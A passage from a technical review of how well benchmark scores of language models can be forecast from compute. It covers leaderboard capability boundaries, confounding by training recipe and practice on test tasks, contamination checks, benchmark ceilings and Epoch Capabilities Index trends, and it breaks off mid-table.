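| One score per range of compute | 4.01 | 5.00 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| Flexible rising curve | 4.00 | 4.92 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Sigmoid | 4.08 | 4.93 | 1.8 | 2.2 |

The sigmoid has the lowest coverage error in the next period, and its loss is nearly the same as the flexible curve's. A single score that ignores compute has a loss only about 25% higher. Part of the boundary's success may therefore come from the best scores changing little within three months, regardless of compute.

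The boundary held better on some benchmarks than on others. The following table shows how well it held on each, and gives the boundary's value at 10²⁴ FLOP when fitted to all periods together.

| Benchmark | Boundary at 10²⁴ FLOP | Transfer to the next period |
|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard | 70% | Coverage error within 2 points |
| GPQA | 42% | Coverage error within 2 points |
| MMLU-Pro | 56% | Coverage error within 2 points |
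| MUSR | 54% | Coverage error within 2 points |
| IFEval | 83% | Somewhat too low in the earliest test |
| MATH level 5 | 54% | Too low, most clearly in the earliest test |

Post-training raises scores most on IFEval and MATH level 5, which contains the hardest problems in MATH. It makes sense that the boundaries for these two benchmarks moved, because post-training methods can improve while pretraining compute stays the same. The largest errors were in a few ranges of medium to high compute.

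A coverage error within 2 points is weak evidence that the boundary is accurate. At −2 points, twice as many models as intended score above the boundary. The error can never exceed +2 points, because coverage cannot exceed 100%, so a boundary far above every model would pass this test. The pinball loss would barely increase, since a boundary 10 points too high adds at most 0.002 per model. Both measures are much better at detecting a boundary that is too low.

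Zhang and colleagues also tested each boundary only within the range of compute shared by the two periods. The results show that a boundary can remain valid for three more months, but not that it can predict the performance of models larger than any in the fit.

Many of the later models shared a base model with earlier ones. If we count only base models with at least ten versions in a period, 202 of the 357 models in the second period came from a base model already common in the first. For these models, the test mostly measures whether post-training improved between the two periods. A stricter test would hold out every base model that appeared in the earlier period.

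Stability also depends on the benchmark. On the first version of the leaderboard, the boundaries for GSM8K and TruthfulQA rose sharply between the first and second of four periods. A developer relying on the earliest curves would have badly underestimated the scores that were possible soon afterwards.

### New evaluations up to March 2026

After the leaderboard closed, Zhang and colleagues evaluated more open models themselves, using the same procedure. Their collection, Proteus-2k, covers models released from April 2024 to March 2026 that were not on the leaderboard. They chose models with many likes on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and added recent releases from well-known laboratories, including OLMo-3 and Nvidia's Nemotron models.

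The boundaries fitted to the leaderboard stayed above the best new scores on most benchmarks. The main exceptions were again on MATH level 5, where the boundary rose mostly at high compute. At lower compute, there was little sign of a general rise.

This extends the test by a year, but many of the models come from older base models. The paper gives the total as about 2,400 models, while its breakdown by base model adds up to 1,346. Of these, 171 belong to named families released after the leaderboard closed (Qwen3, Gemma-3 and SmolLM3), and another 124 belong to families too small to be listed. At least three quarters of the 1,346 therefore come from base models released before the leaderboard closed.

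A boundary at the 98th percentile should also fall below the best scores. If the new models were similar to those on the leaderboard, about 2%, or 27 out of 1,346, should beat it on each benchmark. If hardly any did, the boundary was too high for this group, perhaps because people who submit models to a leaderboard try harder to score well on its benchmarks. Counting the models above the boundary, separately for old and new base models, would be a better test than comparing the boundary with the single best score.

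Zhang and colleagues used Epoch AI's results for closed models with known compute. They found that the boundary rose clearly with compute on GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA, but not on MATH level 5 or a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition. A compute budget would therefore have helped somewhat to predict these models' best science scores, but would have helped little with mathematics.

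## Unusual model families and differences in training recipe

The capability boundaries in the previous section shifted most on mathematics, where developers found ways to raise scores without more pretraining compute. Developers working at the same time also use different training recipes. A researcher who fits one curve to public models can therefore mistake the effect of a recipe for the effect of compute, or one skill's effect for another's.

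### Compute and recipe vary together

The method is called observational because researchers use models as they find them. Each developer chose the compute, data, architecture and post-training of its own models, and these choices tend to change together. For instance, Llama-3 8B scores 66% on MMLU and OPT-66B scores 27%. Llama-3 8B was trained with ten times as much compute and 83 times as many tokens, and it came out two years later. Researchers can't tell from the two scores how much each of these differences contributed. To measure the effect of compute experimentally, they could train 20 models that differ only in compute.

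A confound is a factor that affects the outcome and also varies with the supposed cause, so part of its effect looks like the effect of the supposed cause. The next table gives invented scores for two model families. The newer family has a better training recipe and larger models.

| Compute (FLOP) | Older family | Newer family |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 20% | |
| 10²² | 25% | |
| 10²³ | 30% | 50% |
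| 10²⁴ | | 55% |
| 10²⁵ | | 60% |

Within each family, ten times as much compute adds 5 points. A straight line through all six models rises by 11 points for each tenfold increase. If the newer family's developer used that line to plan a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, it would expect a score of 73% and get 65%. The general formula is

pooled slope = slope within families + Cov(log C, r) / Var(log C)

where r is the number of points that a family's recipe adds at equal compute. Here r is 0 for the older family and 20 for the newer one, and the second term comes to 6.

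The error can also have the opposite sign. Suppose the newer family had the smaller models, scoring 50%, 55% and 60% between 10²¹ and 10²³ FLOP, and the older family had the larger ones, scoring 20%, 25% and 30% between 10²³ and 10²⁵. The pooled line would then fall by 7 points for each tenfold increase in compute, although scores rise by 5 points within each family.

Ruan and colleagues avoid this mistake by fitting a separate line from compute to capability for each family. But they fit a single curve from capability scores to the target score across all families, and differences in training recipe can confound that curve too. If a recipe raises a model's scores on the predictor benchmarks without improving its performance on the target task, the model will fall below the curve.

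### Phi-2 and CodeLlama

The clearest outliers in Ruan and colleagues' collection are Microsoft's Phi models, which were trained partly on text written by another language model, and models specialised in code. The table compares Phi-2 with a model that used almost the same compute, and CodeLlama 7B with the model Meta made it from.

| | Pythia-12B | Phi-2 | Llama-2 7B | CodeLlama 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
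| Compute (10²¹ FLOP) | 21.6 | 22.7 | 84.0 | 105.8 |
| MMLU | 25.6% | 57.9% | 43.8% | 31.1% |
| ARC-C | 41.4% | 61.0% | 53.1% | 39.9% |
| HellaSwag | 70.3% | 74.9% | 77.7% | 60.8% |
| Winogrande | 66.5% | 73.5% | 74.0% | 64.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 33.0% | 44.2% | 39.0% | 37.8% |
| XWinograd | 68.2% | 52.7% | 75.5% | 73.0% |
| HumanEval | 11.6% | 49.4% | 12.8% | 33.5% |

The Phi family is efficient on some tests but not on others. Phi-2 beats Pythia-12B by 32 points on MMLU and 38 on HumanEval, but it scores 16 points lower on XWinograd, a multilingual pronoun test. It scores close to the smallest Pythia and OPT models there, which get about 50%, the level of guessing. Phi-2 does well on Winogrande, which tests pronouns in English, so its weakness is probably in other languages.

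Ruan and colleagues found that most models' scores on PC-1, the measure of general capability, followed a common pattern against compute, while Phi's were well above it. They suggested that uncounted compute was the likely reason, since the formula 6ND covers Phi's own training but not the compute used by the model that wrote its synthetic data.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. A model uses about two operations per parameter to generate a token, so a model with 175 billion parameters would use about 2 × 1.75×10¹¹ × 2×10¹⁰, or 7×10²¹ FLOP, to write 20 billion tokens. That is about six times the 1.17×10²¹ FLOP counted for Phi-1.5, but less than a third of the figure for Phi-2.

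Phi-2's MMLU score almost equals that of Llama 30B, which used 12 times as much compute. For the compute spent generating synthetic text to account for that gap, the same hypothetical text-generating model would have had to produce about 700 billion tokens, half of all the tokens Phi-2 processed in training. Uncounted compute may therefore explain much of Phi-1.5's apparent efficiency but probably only part of Phi-2's, unless one also counts the compute used to train the text-generating model.

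In the observational formula, a family's curve depends on w(f) · log C + b(f). For the Phi and DeepSeek-Coder models, chain-of-thought gains start early and then grow slowly, so this expression has a high value at low compute and a small slope w(f). Phi's slope comes from only two models. MMLU scores show a similar pattern, rising by 14 points from Phi-1.5 to Phi-2 with 19 times the compute, but by 28 points from Llama 7B to Llama 65B with 14 times the compute. Textbook-like data may help small models most, or the recipe may have changed between the two Phi models, but two models are too few to tell which.

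CodeLlama 7B is a cleaner comparison, because Meta made it by continuing to train Llama-2 7B on about half a trillion more tokens, mostly code. The extra training increased total compute by 26% and raised the HumanEval score by 21 points, but it lowered the scores on the other six benchmarks in the table, by as much as 17 points on HellaSwag. Here the content of the data mattered more than the amount of compute.

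### Practice at the test

Some recipes raise a benchmark score by giving the model practice at that kind of test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024). For example, the developers of Qwen included instructions and answers in the pretraining data, and those of StableLM 2 rewrote some of their pretraining data to look more like question answering. Google and Meta chose the data for Gemma and Llama 3 through extensive trials on benchmarks. None of this requires access to the test questions, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues do not treat it as misconduct.

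To measure the effect, the researchers tested 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, and divided them into those trained before and after November 2023. They then fitted

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

where A is accuracy, r is the score from guessing, and c is the point on the log-compute scale at which accuracy begins to rise. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average advantage at equal compute. It came to about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

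The researchers next fine-tuned every model on the same data for each benchmark. They used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K, going through each set three times. The multiple-choice fine-tuning used about 90 million tokens, less than 0.01% of Llama-2's pretraining data. Afterwards, newer models no longer had a significant advantage on either benchmark. Older models had gained far more, and many of them improved by ten points or more from chance level.

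To check this method, the researchers took only older models and fine-tuned a copy of each. The copies gained a slightly larger advantage than the newer models had. Further fine-tuning of both groups removed this advantage. The adjustment can therefore remove an advantage known to come from practice.

### Knowledge and answer format

In a second check, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues swapped the formats of MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag to separate knowledge from familiarity with multiple-choice questions. On MMLU, the prompt usually lists all four options and the model has to pick one. ARC and HellaSwag normally use "cloze" scoring, in which the prompt contains only the question and the researcher compares the probabilities the model assigns to the text of each answer.

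| Benchmark and format | Newer models' advantage at equal compute |
|---|---|
| MMLU, options listed | About 7 points |
| MMLU, cloze | Small, not significant |
| ARC and HellaSwag, cloze | Small, not significant |
| ARC and HellaSwag, options listed | Roughly as large as on MMLU |
| ARC and HellaSwag, options listed, after fine-tuning | No longer large or significant |

After practice on multiple-choice questions, the MMLU scores of the Pythia, Llama-2 and Qwen1.5 families followed similar trends against compute. This is good evidence that newer models led on MMLU largely because they were better at multiple-choice tests, not because they knew more. It also helps explain why the Pythia models' MMLU scores hardly rise with size.

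Practice also changed the amount of compute at which abilities seem to emerge. Among the older models, MMLU scores first rose above guessing at about 10²² FLOP. After the models trained on 64,000 practice questions, this happened at about 6×10²⁰ FLOP, and a linear fit of accuracy against log compute explained 95% of the variation, up from 63%. Switching to the Brier score, which measures errors in the predicted probabilities, did not remove the abrupt rise on MMLU, although some researchers had recommended it for that purpose.

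Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues conclude that training on the test task may be the main way model families become more efficient in Ruan and colleagues' sense. After the adjustment, the improvement since November 2023 in the best accuracy at each level of compute was about a sixth as large. Models moved an average of 7.7 places in the GSM8K ranking and 4.8 in the MMLU ranking. Some progress remained. Llama-3 8B roughly matched Llama-2 70B with similar training compute, and it takes much less compute to run.

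The conclusion is less secure for GSM8K than for MMLU. Fine-tuning on 600,000 mathematics problems may teach a model mathematics as well as the form of the test. If newer models had already learned more mathematics from better pretraining data, they too would gain little from the extra problems, and older models would catch up. Equal scores after fine-tuning therefore cannot show whether the newer models had learned more mathematics or had only practiced the test, and GSM8K has no cloze version that could help separate the two explanations. The lack of a statistically significant difference also does not rule out a modest real one.

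The error in an observational prediction depends on whether the practice also helps with the target task. Suppose it raises a model's MMLU score by 7 points and changes nothing else. With the weights from the agent regression, the predicted AgentBench score would be up to 4 points too high. If practice raised only the GSM8K score, by 19 points, the AgentBoard prediction could be up to 11 points too high. If the target were another multiple-choice test, the practice that raised the MMLU score would probably raise the target score too, and the prediction might stay accurate.

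Fine-tuning every model before testing would remove much of this confound, but it requires suitable data and access to the models' weights. The predictions would also then be about fine-tuned models, while many users want to know how a model performs as released.

### Memorised test questions

Contamination, the leaking of test questions into the training data, is a different problem from practice at the test task. It may raise a model's score on the published questions without helping it answer new questions of the same kind, while practice should help with both.

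On ARC and HellaSwag, newer models led only when the answer options were listed. If they had simply memorised the questions, they would probably have led in the cloze format too. Contamination is therefore an unlikely explanation for the average gap, though individual models may still have memorised some of the answers.

Contamination may affect some benchmarks more than others. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* found that training on more fresh data weakened the effect of contamination, and that long solutions were exponentially harder to memorise than short ones. For example, a model that recalls each token correctly 99% of the time has a 95% chance of reproducing a 5-token answer but only a 5% chance of reproducing a 300-token one. Short-answer predictors such as MMLU may therefore be more exposed than targets that require long solutions, in which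 case predictions for contaminated models would be too high. However, models can sometimes memorise long solutions too, as OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found leading models that could reproduce whole solutions.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* includes a test for contamination that needs no access to training data. It uses two sets of mathematics problems, the older MATH-500 and the 2025 edition of the AIME competition, which became public on 6 February 2025. If scores on both are sigmoid functions of compute, the logit of each is a straight line in log C, and so each logit is also a straight line in the other. Zhang and colleagues therefore fitted

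logit(AIME) = α + β · logit(MATH-500) + γ · after

where "after" is 1 for models released after that date and 0 for the others. Only the later models could have seen the AIME questions in training, so a positive γ would suggest that the questions had leaked.

With 90 models, the estimated shift γ was positive but not statistically significant (p = 0.15). The researchers found no clear evidence of contamination but could not rule out a modest effect.

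Even a clear result would have been hard to interpret, because later models also differ in other ways. Training in long reasoning may help more on AIME than on the easier MATH-500, which would make γ positive without any leak. If later models had been trained on more of the MATH-500 questions, that would inflate their scores on that test and make γ too low. Because γ is an average, it could also stay small even if a few models had memorised every question.

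Single outliers need a separate check. The post-trained version of Llama-3.2 1B with the outlying BIG-Bench Hard score also scores 48% on MATH level 5, compared with 8% for the next best version. Its name includes "Benchmaxx", which suggests, but does not prove, that its maker was aiming for high benchmark scores.

### Before and after post-training

The compute estimate also leaves out post-training. Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of post-training in two ways. They calculated how far each official base model fell below the capability boundary, and they subtracted each base model's score from that of its best post-trained version. The second measure compares models with the same pretraining, so differences in pretraining data cannot confound it.

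By both measures, the gains across the range of compute were large on MATH level 5 and the instruction-following test IFEval, and much smaller on MMLU-Pro, BIG-Bench Hard, GPQA and MUSR. A plausible reason is that a model acquires most of its factual knowledge in pretraining, whereas post-training can teach it to follow instructions and work through problems.

The gain on MMLU-Pro is small compared with the large gains that older models made on MMLU after practice, probably because the two studies used models from different periods. Many of the base models behind the leaderboard's second version come from newer families such as Llama-3 and Qwen2, which could probably already handle the multiple-choice format.

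Taking the best version exaggerates the gains from typical post-training, especially for popular base models. But this applies to all six benchmarks, so it does not easily explain why the gain is so much larger on MATH level 5 than on MMLU-Pro.

Post-training affects models unevenly, so it is risky to mix base and post-trained versions. If a researcher fits a curve to base models' scores and applies it to post-trained models, differences between the two groups will look like differences in capability. A PCA of post-trained models by Zhang and colleagues supports this concern. Three components explained about 95% of the variance, but only PC-1 rose clearly with compute.

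### The base model as a common cause

Two skills can be correlated across a leaderboard even if neither affects the other, because both depend on the base model. In *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025), Jin and colleagues control for this by grouping models by base model. They use more than 1,500 models and six benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard.

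Like Ruan and colleagues, they assume that a few capabilities determine the benchmark scores. The difference is that one capability may also affect another. In simplified form, the assumptions are

x = Gz and z = Az + ε

where x contains the benchmark scores, z the capabilities, and G the weights that link them. A contains the effects of capabilities on each other, and ε the variation that each capability has of its own. PCA cannot represent such effects, because it makes its components uncorrelated. The analysis produced a chain of three capabilities, running from general problem-solving to instruction following to mathematical reasoning.

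A correlation between two capabilities does not show which one affects the other. Jin and colleagues infer the direction from differences between groups of models built on different base models. Suppose that one more point in instruction following adds 0.5 points in mathematics, and that everything else affecting mathematics has a variance of 1. Suppose also that instruction following has a variance of 1 in the first group and 4 in the second. Only the regression in the causal direction then has the same slope in both groups. Predicting mathematics from instruction following gives a slope of 0.5 in each, while the reverse regression gives 0.4 in the first group and 1.0 in the second.

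This reasoning assumes that the true effect is the same in both groups and that nothing else influences both capabilities. The second assumption is doubtful for post-trained models. A team that chooses its post-training data carefully may improve both instruction following and mathematics, and grouping by base model does not remove that influence. Six benchmarks are also a small number for identifying three capabilities. The chain is best treated as a hypothesis. A developer could test it by training copies of one base model on instruction following alone and checking whether their mathematics improves.

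Flaws in benchmarks can also create false links between capabilities. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) uses statistical models of more than 4,000 leaderboard entries to separate real differences in capability from artefacts of evaluation. For instance, if two benchmarks share an awkward answer format, models that handle it well will score higher on both, whatever skills the benchmarks are meant to measure.

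### Does programming ability drive agent performance?

HumanEval had the largest weight in both of Ruan and colleagues' agent regressions, but that weight does not support their causal claim that the scaling law identifies programming capabilities "as driving agent performance".

The method can give a benchmark weight even when agent performance doesn't depend on the skill it measures. Suppose scores on two benchmarks always rise and fall together, and agent performance depends only on the first. PCA combines them into one component, and a regression on that component gives both the same weight. HumanEval's weight may likewise include the effects of other skills that tend to accompany programming.

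Even if the weights were causal, they would not imply that training on code produces better agents, because such training can lower other scores. CodeLlama 7B, which is Llama-2 7B trained further on code, gains on HumanEval but loses on MMLU and other tests. Multiplied by the AgentBench weights, these changes add up to only 0.03 logits, since the losses cancel almost the whole gain from HumanEval. With the AgentBoard weights, they add up to 0.82 logits, which would more than double the odds of success. These sums are rough, because they leave out GSM8K and apply weights from instruction-tuned models to base models, but they show that the two regressions imply very different effects from the same extra training.

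A developer could test whether training on code improves a model's performance as an agent by continuing to train one copy of a base model on code and another on an equal amount of other text, giving both the same instruction tuning, and testing them on agent tasks. Ruan and colleagues' collection includes a pair close to this, the chat version of Llama-2 and the instruction-tuned version of CodeLlama, but the two also differ in their instruction tuning.

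### Predictions that need no causal reading

If strong programming scores and good agent performance continue to occur together, HumanEval will help predict the agent scores of finished models, even if programming skill isn't what causes good agent performance. This requires new models to resemble those used to fit the curve. Predictions for an unusual model like Phi-2 call for more caution, because a curve based on MMLU and HumanEval may badly overestimate its performance on a task in Persian.

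A developer's forecast for its own next model can be closer to a causal estimate. If the data mixture, the ratio of data to parameters and the post-training stay the same, compute is nearly the only thing that changes. The forecast becomes less reliable if the developer also improves the recipe, as most do.

Ruan and colleagues tested each model with and without chain-of-thought prompting, so the prompt caused the difference in those models' scores. Predicting the gain for stronger models still relies on the trend across families.

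Using capability scores to choose a training recipe requires a causal link. Ruan and colleagues suggest that PC-1 might serve as a target for pretraining, so that developers could compare architectures or data mixtures on small models. But practice with multiple-choice questions would raise PC-1 by raising the MMLU score, so a developer that kept the highest-scoring data mixture might select for practice at the tests. Scoring MMLU in the cloze format would reduce this risk, as would evaluating the chosen mixture on benchmarks not used to choose it.

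## Benchmark ceilings and predictions beyond the best current models

Even a benchmark that no developer has trained for becomes less useful as a predictor once it saturates. At that point, the best models score so close to the ceiling that the benchmark no longer separates them. The ceiling of the target task also matters, because it determines how far an S-shaped curve can still rise.

### Noise near the ceiling

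If a model answers each of n questions correctly with probability p, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). Converting the score to a logit stretches the scale near 0 and 1, so the standard error of the logit is approximately

1 / √(n · p(1 − p))

The table gives both errors for a test with 500 questions.

| Score | Wrong answers | Error in the score (points) | Error in the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
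| 50% | 250 | 2.2 | 0.09 |
| 90% | 50 | 1.3 | 0.15 |
| 98% | 10 | 0.6 | 0.32 |
| 99% | 5 | 0.4 | 0.45 |

As a benchmark score approaches 100%, sampling noise in the score shrinks but sampling noise in its logit grows. If ten times as much compute adds 2 to the logit, this noise makes a model's equivalent compute uncertain by about 11% at a score of 50% and about 44% at 98%. Reducing the logit's standard error at 98% to 0.09, its value at 50%, would take a test of about 6,400 questions.

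Ruan and colleagues fit a curve to raw scores, which keeps this noise from dominating the fit. But the noise becomes a problem again when a researcher converts a high score back into capability or equivalent compute.

Flawed questions cause an error that a longer test doesn't reduce. Suppose 3% of the questions have a wrong answer key, so correct answers to them earn no points. A model that gets 98% of the sound questions right scores 95.1% overall, and one that gets 99.5% of them right scores 96.5%. The second model's logit is 1.40 higher on the sound questions but only 0.36 higher on the whole test.

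If u is the highest score a model can reach, the corrected logit of a score y is ln(y / (u − y)). Near the ceiling, the logit depends heavily on u. The best score on SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025 was 80.9%. Its logit is 1.4 if the ceiling is 100%, but 3.4 if the faulty problems that OpenAI found lower the ceiling to 83.6%.

### How the assumed ceiling changes a forecast

Suppose the models in a family score 40% at 10²³ FLOP and 60% at 10²⁴. The next table shows scores extrapolated from three sigmoids that pass through both points but have different ceilings.

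| Assumed ceiling | 10²³ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40% | 60% | 77% | 88% |
| 80% | 40% | 60% | 72% | 77% |
| 65% | 40% | 60% | 64% | 65% |

More models would help to choose between the curves only if some scored high enough for the curve to bend. Ruan and colleagues fix the ceiling at 100%, which makes forecasts too high for a benchmark with many flawed questions. The capability boundaries fitted to leaderboard models avoid this problem by estimating the ceiling from the data, but a temporary plateau among current models can then look like a permanent limit.

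### Why PC-1 stops separating strong models

PC-1 is a weighted sum of benchmark scores, so it also has a ceiling. Suppose all eight predictor benchmarks follow the same sigmoid in some underlying capability, and PC-1 gives each a weight of 0.354. Suppose also that the target task follows an equally steep sigmoid but is much harder.

| Underlying capability | Score on each predictor | PC-1 | Score on the target |
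|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.41 | 0.2% |
| 2 | 88% | 2.49 | 2% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 2.78 | 12% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 2.82 | 50% |

Capability rises by the same amount from each row to the next, but the gains in PC-1 shrink from 1.08 to 0.29 to 0.04. The target score rises by 38 points over the last step, so a curve that predicts it from PC-1 must be almost vertical there. If an awkward answer format lowered a model's score by one percentage point on every predictor, its PC-1 would fall by 0.03, about two thirds of the gap between the last two rows.

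Restricting the table to strong models doesn't solve the problem, because saturated benchmarks vary little among such models. PCA therefore gives those benchmarks little weight, and PC-1 mostly reflects the few that still vary. Rescaling every benchmark to the same spread would restore the saturated benchmarks' weight but also magnify their noise.

Ruan and colleagues claimed in 2024 that PC-1 spanned about five orders of magnitude of compute. Llama-3 70B, near the top of their range, used more than 40,000 times as much compute as OPT-125M, near the bottom. Newer models lie well beyond that range. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used 5×10²⁶ FLOP, about 80 times as much as Llama-3 70B.

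No published study appears to test which of the eight benchmarks in PC-1 still separate the strongest models of 2026. Winogrande and MMLU may not. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, expect that OpenAI's o1 and o3 would both come close to full marks on Winogrande. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro score about 90% on MMLU-Pro, which is harder than MMLU. To test the other six (ARC-C, HellaSwag, GSM8K, TruthfulQA, XWinograd and HumanEval), a researcher would have to collect new scores and compare the gaps between models with the noise in those scores. All eight may still be useful for comparing small models.

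### Joining overlapping benchmarks on one scale

The main remedy is to place easy and hard benchmarks on a common scale, so that harder tests can take over where easier ones saturate. Ho and colleagues use the equation

score(m,b) = σ(α(b) · (C(m) − D(b)))

C(m) is the capability of model m, and D(b) is the difficulty of benchmark b, in the same units. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope α(b) depends on how much the benchmark's questions differ in difficulty. Unlike PC-1, capability has no ceiling, because it is part of the sigmoid's input, as the skills are in Sloth.

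A small example shows how the scale connects models evaluated on different tests. For simplicity, every slope is 1 and the easy test has a difficulty of 0.

1. Model A scores 73% on the easy test. The logit of 73% is 1, so A's capability is 1.
2. A scores 27% on a medium test, a logit of −1, so that test has a difficulty of 2.
3. Model B scores 73% on the medium test, so its capability is 3.
4. B scores 27% on a hard test, which therefore has a difficulty of 4.

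Model A was not run on the hard test, but the equation predicts that it would score σ(1 − 4), or about 5%. Errors build up along such a chain of comparisons. With 500 questions per test, each logit has a standard error of 0.10, and the hard test's estimated difficulty, which depends on four logits, has a standard error of 0.20. When models are run on many of the same tests, more than one chain connects two points on the scale, which reduces the error.

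In practice the slopes are unknown too, so Ho and colleagues estimate the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. Their data contain 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible combinations. They left out models with scores on three benchmarks or fewer. All capabilities and difficulties start at 0 and all slopes at 1. An algorithm then takes a few seconds to adjust them to minimise the squared errors in the predicted scores, with a small penalty for large values.

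The scores alone can't determine the scale's zero point or its units. Adding 1 to every capability and every difficulty changes no prediction, and neither does doubling all of them while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore fix Winogrande's difficulty at 0 and its slope at 1. GPT-4 then has a capability of 1.60, o3 has 2.51 and GPT-5 has 2.65, which give expected Winogrande scores of 83%, 92.5% and 93.4%. The 0.9-point gap between o3 and GPT-5 is smaller than the sampling error of a 500-question test, which is about 1.1 points for scores near 93%.

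The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the same method to newer data and uses a different scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. One unit on the paper's scale corresponds to about 24 ECI points. Epoch AI notes that benchmarks with steep curves are likely to saturate quickly, while those with shallower curves separate models over a wider range. For example, on a 500-question test with a slope of 4, the standard error of a model's capability is 0.02 when capability equals difficulty and 0.61 when capability is two units higher. With a slope of 1, the error rises only from 0.09 to 0.14.

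The equation assumes that scores can range from 0% to 100%. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that errors in a benchmark can lower the ceiling and that guessing can raise the floor. They also suspect that their difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are too high, because nearly all models score close to zero on them, and scores on the flat part of a sigmoid provide little information.

That uncertainty has a large effect on forecasts. Suppose the best model scores 2% on a new benchmark, and the best models improve by 0.55 units per year, the paper's estimated rate. If the slope is 6, the model is 0.65 units below the benchmark's difficulty, and the best models would reach 50% in 14 months. If the slope is 3, the gap is 1.30 units, and they would take 28 months.

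### Uncertainty and tests of the scale

The paper's error bars show how far a model's estimated capability can move before the total error of the fit rises by 5%. They measure sensitivity and don't correspond to a stated probability. Epoch AI now publishes a 90% interval with each model's score on the index. In the data from 1 September 2026, Claude Fable 5 scores 162.5 (159.3 to 165.8) and GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.7 (159.0 to 164.9). These intervals mostly overlap, so we can't tell from the index which model is more capable. The width of Claude Fable 5's interval equals about five and a half months of progress by the best models.

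To test the equation, Ho and colleagues repeatedly hid a tenth of the scores and predicted them from the rest. The typical error was about 10 percentage points. A straight line cut off at 0% and 100% did as well as the sigmoid, so the data do not establish the exact shape of the curves near the ceiling, which matters most for extrapolation. The test also mostly measured interpolation, because the hidden scores were chosen at random.

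In a harder test, Ho and colleagues predicted METR's time horizon, a measure that the fit didn't use. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model can complete with a given success rate. They fitted a line from capability to the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models that had both, and it predicted the remaining 40% with an R² of 0.85. When single benchmarks were used as the predictor instead, the median R² was 0.62 across the 18 with enough data. FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, reached 0.97, but only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a time horizon.

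A single capability score misses some specialisation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its score predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models showed roughly the reverse pattern. The estimates also depend on the choice of benchmarks. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence without changing any questions or answers. Still, when Ho and colleagues dropped random sets of benchmarks 100 times, the estimated rate of progress stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units per year in 95% of the fits.

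They also checked whether developers had inflated the capability estimates by optimising for particular benchmarks. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on benchmarks that leading developers had reported than on others, equivalent to less than three months of progress. Splitting the benchmarks at random often produced differences nearly as large, so the result is weak evidence of inflation.

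### The faster rise since 2024

The best scores on the index have risen faster since 2024. Using the September 2026 data, Epoch AI fitted one line to ten non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and another to 13 reasoning models, from o1-mini (September 2024) to Claude Fable 5 (June 2026). Each model had the highest score among models of its kind when it came out. The non-reasoning line rises by 6 points per year and the reasoning line by 14.

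In an earlier analysis of data up to December 2025, Epoch AI fitted a line that could bend once. The best fit put the bend in April 2024, when the slope rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points per year. The 90% intervals run from 6 to 11 for the earlier slope and from 13 to 18 for the later one, and the bend could lie anywhere between March 2023 and August 2024. The bent line fitted better than a straight one, even after a penalty for its extra parameters, but Epoch AI did not compare it with a smoothly accelerating curve.

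Reasoning models could have caused the bend in April 2024 even though the first of them came later, because a line that can bend but not jump has to start rising before a sudden increase in order to reach it. In the September 2026 analysis, where the two lines are separate, the reasoning line starts almost 5 points above the other.

Most other measures also show an acceleration. METR's time horizon began to grow faster in 2024, and Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* (April 2026) found an acceleration in three of four measures. The exception was an index based on WeirdML V2, where models have five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. This might be because developers have not focused their recent reinforcement learning on that kind of task. However, the index has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so an acceleration would also be hard to detect.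 If the first explanation is right, the faster rise in the other measures may partly reflect which skills developers train and benchmarks measure.

A break in the trend makes a straight line through earlier dates increasingly wrong. After t years, the error is

(new slope − old slope) · t

A forecast that assumes a gain of 8.3 points per year when the actual gain is 15.5 will be 7 points too low after one year and 14 after two. If the non-reasoning line continued to June 2026, it would reach about 144 points, 19 below Claude Fable 5.

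A prediction interval gives little protection against a change in trend, because it reflects how closely models followed the old line. In September 2024, o1-mini fell inside the non-reasoning line's 90% interval. Three months later, o1 scored 142.7, above the interval's upper limit of about 139. That interval was also fitted with hindsight, since its data included non-reasoning models released up to February 2025.

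Breaks are also difficult to detect as they happen. Ho and colleagues tested an automatic method on simulated data. It could usually detect a doubling of the rate of progress within two or three months, but it also falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none.

### Small models and large ones

A benchmark can saturate because developers build larger models or because small models improve. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* separates the two with a model of size and time:

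logit(q) = α + βx + φ(t) + δg + θxg

Here q is the 98th percentile of scores, x is the logarithm of the number of parameters, and φ(t) is a smooth trend over time. The indicator g is 0 in the early period and 1 in the late period, so the effect of size is β in the early period and β + θ in the late one. The next table gives the estimates at the beginning and end of the data, which run from 2022 to 2026.

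| Benchmark | Size effect, early | Size effect, late | Boundary at 13 billion parameters, early | Boundary at 13 billion parameters, late |
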